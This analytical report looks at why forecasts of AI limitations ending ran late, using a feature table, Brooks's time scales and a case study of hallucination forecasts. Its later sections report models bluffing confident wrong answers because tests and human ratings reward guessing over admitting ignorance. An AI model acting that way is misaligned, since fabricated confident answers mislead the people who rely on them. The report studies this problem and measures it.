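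With this correction at one end and the stricter readings at the other, the median ratio ranges from about 2 to 7 for the test stage, and from about 5 to more than 12 for ordinary use. A limitation predicted to vanish in ten years would typically take 20 to 70 years to be overcome on a test, and 50 years or more in ordinary use. If a limitation is already decades old, the chance that it will be overcome on a test within the next ten years is between 3.5 and 60 per cent. The higher figure is the better guide only if the pace since 2015 continues.

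## What separated lasting limitations from short-lived ones

A chance of between 3.5 and 60 per cent is little help in judging a particular limitation. The task may offer better clues. A limitation should last longer if the task keeps producing rare situations that nobody can list in advance, if it leaves little room for error, if an opponent adapts to the computer, or if a solution is useless until many people adopt it. It should end sooner if a computer can easily score attempts, and if a general method is already improving with more data and computing power.

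The table compares 13 limitations on these six features. The year is when the forecast was made or, for altered pictures, when the paper describing the weakness was published. The methods column describes the situation in that year. The last column gives the number of years to the test stage, with a plus sign for limitations that have not ended.

| Limitation | Rare situations | Low tolerance for error | Adapting opponent | Needs wide adoption | Cheap automatic scoring | Method already improving | Years |
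| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, 1954 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | 71 |
| Chess, 1957 | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | 40 |
| Important theorem, 1957 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | 69 |
| Household robots, 1964 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | 62+ |
| Nearly bug-free software, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | 54+ |
| Common sense, 1984 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | 35 to 42 |
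| Speech, 1995 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly | 21 |
| Spam, 2004 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | 11 |
| Passwords, 2004 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 22+ |
| Driving, 2012 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | 8 |
| Altered pictures, 2013 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | 13+ |
| Go, 2014 | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Famous open problem, 2024 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

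### Rare situations and costly mistakes

Driving, housework, common-sense reasoning and software all involve situations that nobody anticipated. Alan Turing worked out a way to estimate how often new ones will turn up. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be something new. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to facts, but it also works for situations in driving.

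The invented car can meet a million kinds of odd situation. In 10 million miles it has about 100,000 odd encounters, and about 90,500 of those involve a kind it meets only once. Turing's estimate is therefore 90.5 per cent, which matches the share of kinds the engineers have missed. A company could calculate this from its own driving records without knowing what the missing situations are.

Translation is the strongest counterexample to the pattern that open-ended tasks stay hard for computers. People can write endlessly many sentences, and understanding them takes endless knowledge, yet the limitation ended for most major languages. New sentences consist mostly of familiar words and constructions, and people had already written an enormous number of sentences. There is no comparable record of what people's hands feel as they work in a kitchen. Open-ended tasks therefore seem likely to stay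 hard mainly when there is no large record of people doing them.

How long a limitation lasted depended on whether someone could catch a mistake before it did damage. Low tolerance for error fits self-driving cars, household robots and the translation of contracts, but it doesn't fit mathematical proofs, which tolerate no errors and which AI became good at before housework. A checker can reject a bad proof before anyone relies on it. OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6 per cent of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, and the failures did no harm, whereas a robot that was right 6 per cent of the time would be dangerous. People also put up with dictation software that misheard the odd word, because they could catch its mistakes in time.

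### Opponents and adoption

Attackers have kept altered pictures, stolen passwords and software flaws a problem for years. Spammers also try to get past defenses, but good filters still keep nearly all spam out of people's inboxes. Spammers earn so little per message that they have to send huge numbers, and messages sent in bulk resemble one another, which makes them easier to filter. A criminal who writes a fake purchase order for one company doesn't need to send it in bulk, and such messages still get through.

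In games, an opponent can even help a program improve. A Go program can play against itself millions of times and learn from every loss, because the rules limit what any opponent can do. This training took Go programs past the best professionals, though Kellin Pelrine showed in 2023 that they could still be beaten.

The need for wide adoption explains why passwords lasted better than any other factor in the table, and it also slowed sender checks for email and memory-safe programming languages. The best counterexample also involves passwords. About three years after Apple, Google and Microsoft backed passkeys, more than a third of accounts at nine large companies had one. Adoption is much less of an obstacle when a few companies can decide for everyone. Spam filters didn't need wide adoption, because an email provider could install one without asking senders to change anything.

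### Scoring and methods that improve

Computers overcame limitations in Go and mathematics soon after recent forecasts. In both fields, a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. This was already true of chess in 1957, yet computers took another forty years to beat the world champion. Automatic checking is of little use without either a method that can learn from the results or enough computing power to search for good moves without learning.

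The feature that best fits the limitations overcome since 2015 is a general method that improves with data and computing power. Such methods replaced hand-built knowledge in speech, vision and translation. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2018 lecture quoted in Fortune (2026) that it "works much better to have a system that has no linguistic knowledge whatsoever". He meant knowledge put in by people, since the system learns a great deal about language in training.

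Altered pictures are the hardest case for this view. Researchers had a method that improved with larger networks and more training pictures, and a standard test to measure it, but progress slowed to two or three points a year. Chess is also a difficult case, because search programs improved steadily as computers got faster but started so far below the world champion that catching up took decades. Besides knowing that a method is improving, a forecaster has to know how fast it is improving and how far it has to go.

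Both rows on mathematics end with the same proofs in 2026, so the forecast from 2024 was bound to have a shorter wait. The drop from 69 years to two is therefore not evidence that a better method shortened the wait, even though the rows differ only in the column on methods. It is fairer to compare limitations that were all still open in 2024. Famous open problems were solved within two years, while household robots and nearly bug-free software did not arrive. The features fit these outcomes reasonably well, since household robots lack both an easy way to score attempts and large collections of data, and software can be scored only partially.

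### Features chosen in hindsight

The main weakness of this comparison is that the features were an answer to outcomes already known. Suppose someone tries 20 irrelevant features on a small set of cases, and each has a one-in-ten chance of appearing to fit. The chance that at least one will appear to fit is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The table has only 13 cases and six features, each with three possible values, so it could show a convincing pattern by luck. Many entries are also debatable. Someone who didn't know that spam filters had worked might have put "Yes" under rare situations instead of "Partly".

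The cases are not independent either, since the same advances in neural networks helped end several of them. The table includes the two quickest endings because their forecasters had been too pessimistic, but it omits forecasters who expected a quick win at a game or a mathematics problem and got one. The features are worth asking about when judging a new forecast, but this evidence doesn't justify turning them into a score. A proper test would be to fill in the table for today's open limitations, publish it, and wait to see which ones last.

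### Brooks's four time scales

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks offered an explanation that depends less on the task. He thinks people make outrageously wrong predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds.

| Process | How long it takes | One of Brooks's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | 10 to 20 years to a solid laboratory demonstration, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from a 1943 model of neurons to the language models of the 2020s |
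| Hype | Sometimes less than a year | Advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses, absent in mid-2025 and everywhere a year later |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, which began in 1991 and which Microsoft adopted in 2012 |
| Changing the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

Once an idea works in the laboratory, improvements often come in a rush, every six months or so. Anyone who expects deployment to move that fast will be wrong by decades. *Deployment at scale takes decades* gives an example from Brooks's own research. A robot that maps its surroundings gradually loses track of where it is, because small errors add up. In 1985 Brooks and two researchers in Toulouse independently proposed that when the robot recognises a place it has been before, it should correct its estimates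 of all the positions in between. The idea took about thirty years to start becoming practical, and cheap graphics processors have since made it usable on a large scale.

Brooks's time scales fit driving and passwords well. His time scale for research is harder to test because the starting point is so flexible. He counts about sixty years of research behind language models, but he also says that they came a decade after the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012. Counting from 2012 would put them at the short end of his range.

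A reader objected that these cycles seem to be getting shorter, and that generative AI might take about 10 years where older inventions took 20 to 50. Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in every one of his examples, and that there was no reason to think the claim was true now.

People have often believed that a computing limitation would soon vanish, and they have usually been wrong. These mistakes don't show whether AI is an exception, but the recent surge of solved problems in mathematics is good evidence that it is one for research. Research on robots or batteries may speed up much less because, unlike mathematics, it needs laboratories.

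The evidence on deployment is mixed. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025. That was more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had expected, but still a small share three years after ChatGPT came out. Revenue grew very fast for software that supposedly takes 20 years to spread. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, which superforecasters had not expected even by December. But people can pay for a tool long before they can depend on it without checking its work, so revenue is weak evidence about the ordinary-use stage.

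### Do people with something to sell predict worse?

Many of the worst forecasts came from people who stood to gain from them. Musk sells cars, General Motors wanted investors to see it as a technology company, and Dostert's institute received a government grant two years after his demonstration. A simple rule would be to distrust forecasts from anyone who benefits when people believe them.

Todd's comparison is good evidence against the simple rule, since the heads of AI companies forecast more accurately than superforecasters, who had nothing to sell. Company leaders see models months before the public does, so their knowledge may outweigh their bias on short-term questions. That advantage should shrink for forecasts ten years ahead, which Todd's comparison doesn't cover.

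Forecasts made with the same commercial interest can also miss by very different amounts. Gates sold software when he made his forecasts about speech and spam, but the overrun ratio is 2.1 for speech and nearly 6 for spam. Brin and Musk both had self-driving cars to promote. Brin promised something easier, and it arrived about three years late, while Musk's complete autonomy still hasn't arrived. The content of a forecast seems to matter at least as much as the forecaster's motive.

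Lists of prominent forecasts don't settle the matter. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five of its 12 forecasts by August, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The misses include forecasts by Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and the claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete, made by Hinton, who was mainly an academic but also worked for Google at the time. Five cases are too few to compare industry and academic forecasters, and the site picks what it calls the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful.

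Forecasters without a financial stake can also be too optimistic. Open Philanthropy cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive evidence that users had expected faster progress than occurred. Sceptics can have interests of their own, as Brooks does when he criticises makers of rival robots. A forecaster's stake in the outcome is a good reason to check how the promised result is defined, but a poor basis for estimating how late it will be.

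### Suleyman's forecast about made-up answers

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the chatbot company Inflection AI, predicted that language models' hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz reports in *AI gets accurate* that Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against the forecast, then complained that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as still being wrong 20 per cent of the time.

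*Tech experts are starting to doubt* (O'Brien, 2023) reported in August that some experts considered the problem unfixable. Crovitz was more hopeful because he expected businesses and governments to pay only for models they could trust. His company licenses reliability ratings of news sources to Microsoft, so he had a commercial interest too.

In September 2025, OpenAI researchers and a colleague published an explanation of why models make things up. They asked a leading model three times for the birthday of one author, Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such answers to both stages of training.

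In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. They take equal numbers of true and false statements and count a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this method missorts 10 per cent of them, the model will produce errors at least about 20 per cent of the time, apart from correction terms that are usually small.

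Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. By Turing's estimate, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model has probably never seen about 20 per cent of the birthdays it will have to produce. Each of those has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The text the model imitates usually contains a date rather than an admission of ignorance, so the model gives a date too and is nearly always wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks about concepts that don't exist, cites several studies showing that models are more likely to make things up about a concept the rarer it is in their training text.

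The second stage of training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn nothing, so guessing can only help. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the other gave partial credit. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and taking off *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A model with a probability *p* of being right can then expect to score

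*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. When *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with 80 per cent confidence should not answer.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their ratings also rewards bluffing. The paper argues that some made-up answers are unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues disagree, pointing out that a program could answer from a fixed database and say "I don't know" to everything else. They are right in principle, but such a program would be much less useful than a chatbot.

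### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models' recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At first only three models scored above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* then reported a new best score of 13. A model with that score that gets more than 33 per cent of answers right must also get more than 20 per cent wrong. Gemini 3 Pro led because it got an unusually large share right, so it almost certainly missed Suleyman's standard shortly before the end of 2025.

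The published "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page defines it as the share of wrong answers among only those questions that a model did not get right. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is therefore

(100 − percentage right) × hallucination rate

The September figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The company updated the test in between, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. The percentage of correct answers for Claude Opus 5.5 is derived from its overall score.

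| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | 50% | 15% | 7.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 63% | 51% | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 48% | 4% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | 58% | 11% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October | About 65% | 50% | 17 |

A low hallucination rate can mean that a model rarely answers. The lowest rate on the test's page, 1 per cent, belongs to a very small model that presumably declines most of the questions. Argon made far fewer mistakes than GPT-6 Astra in September but also got 13 per cent fewer of all the questions right.

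Argon nevertheless tied with GPT-6 Astra on the company's overall index, which includes this test. That gives some support to Kalai and colleagues, because a model that guessed less did not fall behind once a major ranking took off points for mistakes. But the penalty is only one point, so a model still gains by guessing whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. And a year after the paper came out, OpenAI's own best model still gave a wrong answer, rather than declining to answer, on about half of the questions it didn't get right.

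By Suleyman's 20 per cent standard, the limitation had ended on this test by September 2026. The overrun ratio is about 1.3 if his deadline was the end of 2025, and about 2.2 if it was the start of that year. But whether a model meets the standard depends on the questions. The questions in this test were hard, and models may already have been wrong less than 20 per cent of the time on easy ones in 2023.

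For factual errors by language models, the six features would have suggested in 2023 that accuracy would improve but errors would persist. The models were improving quickly, and computers could score factual questions cheaply, so the share of right answers was likely to rise. But rare facts can't all be in the training text, and in law or medicine one invented source can do serious harm. The scoring also rewarded the wrong behaviour, and changing it depended on many test makers and rankings, so the problem is partly one of adoption. Accuracy did improve and errors did persist, but this report applies the features in 2026, when the outcome is already known.

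Models still fall short on everyday questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a 2026 test in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff checked the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive topics such as asylum support. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated rules as current, or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied throughout the country. Someone who asks what benefits they can claim can't easily notice either mistake.
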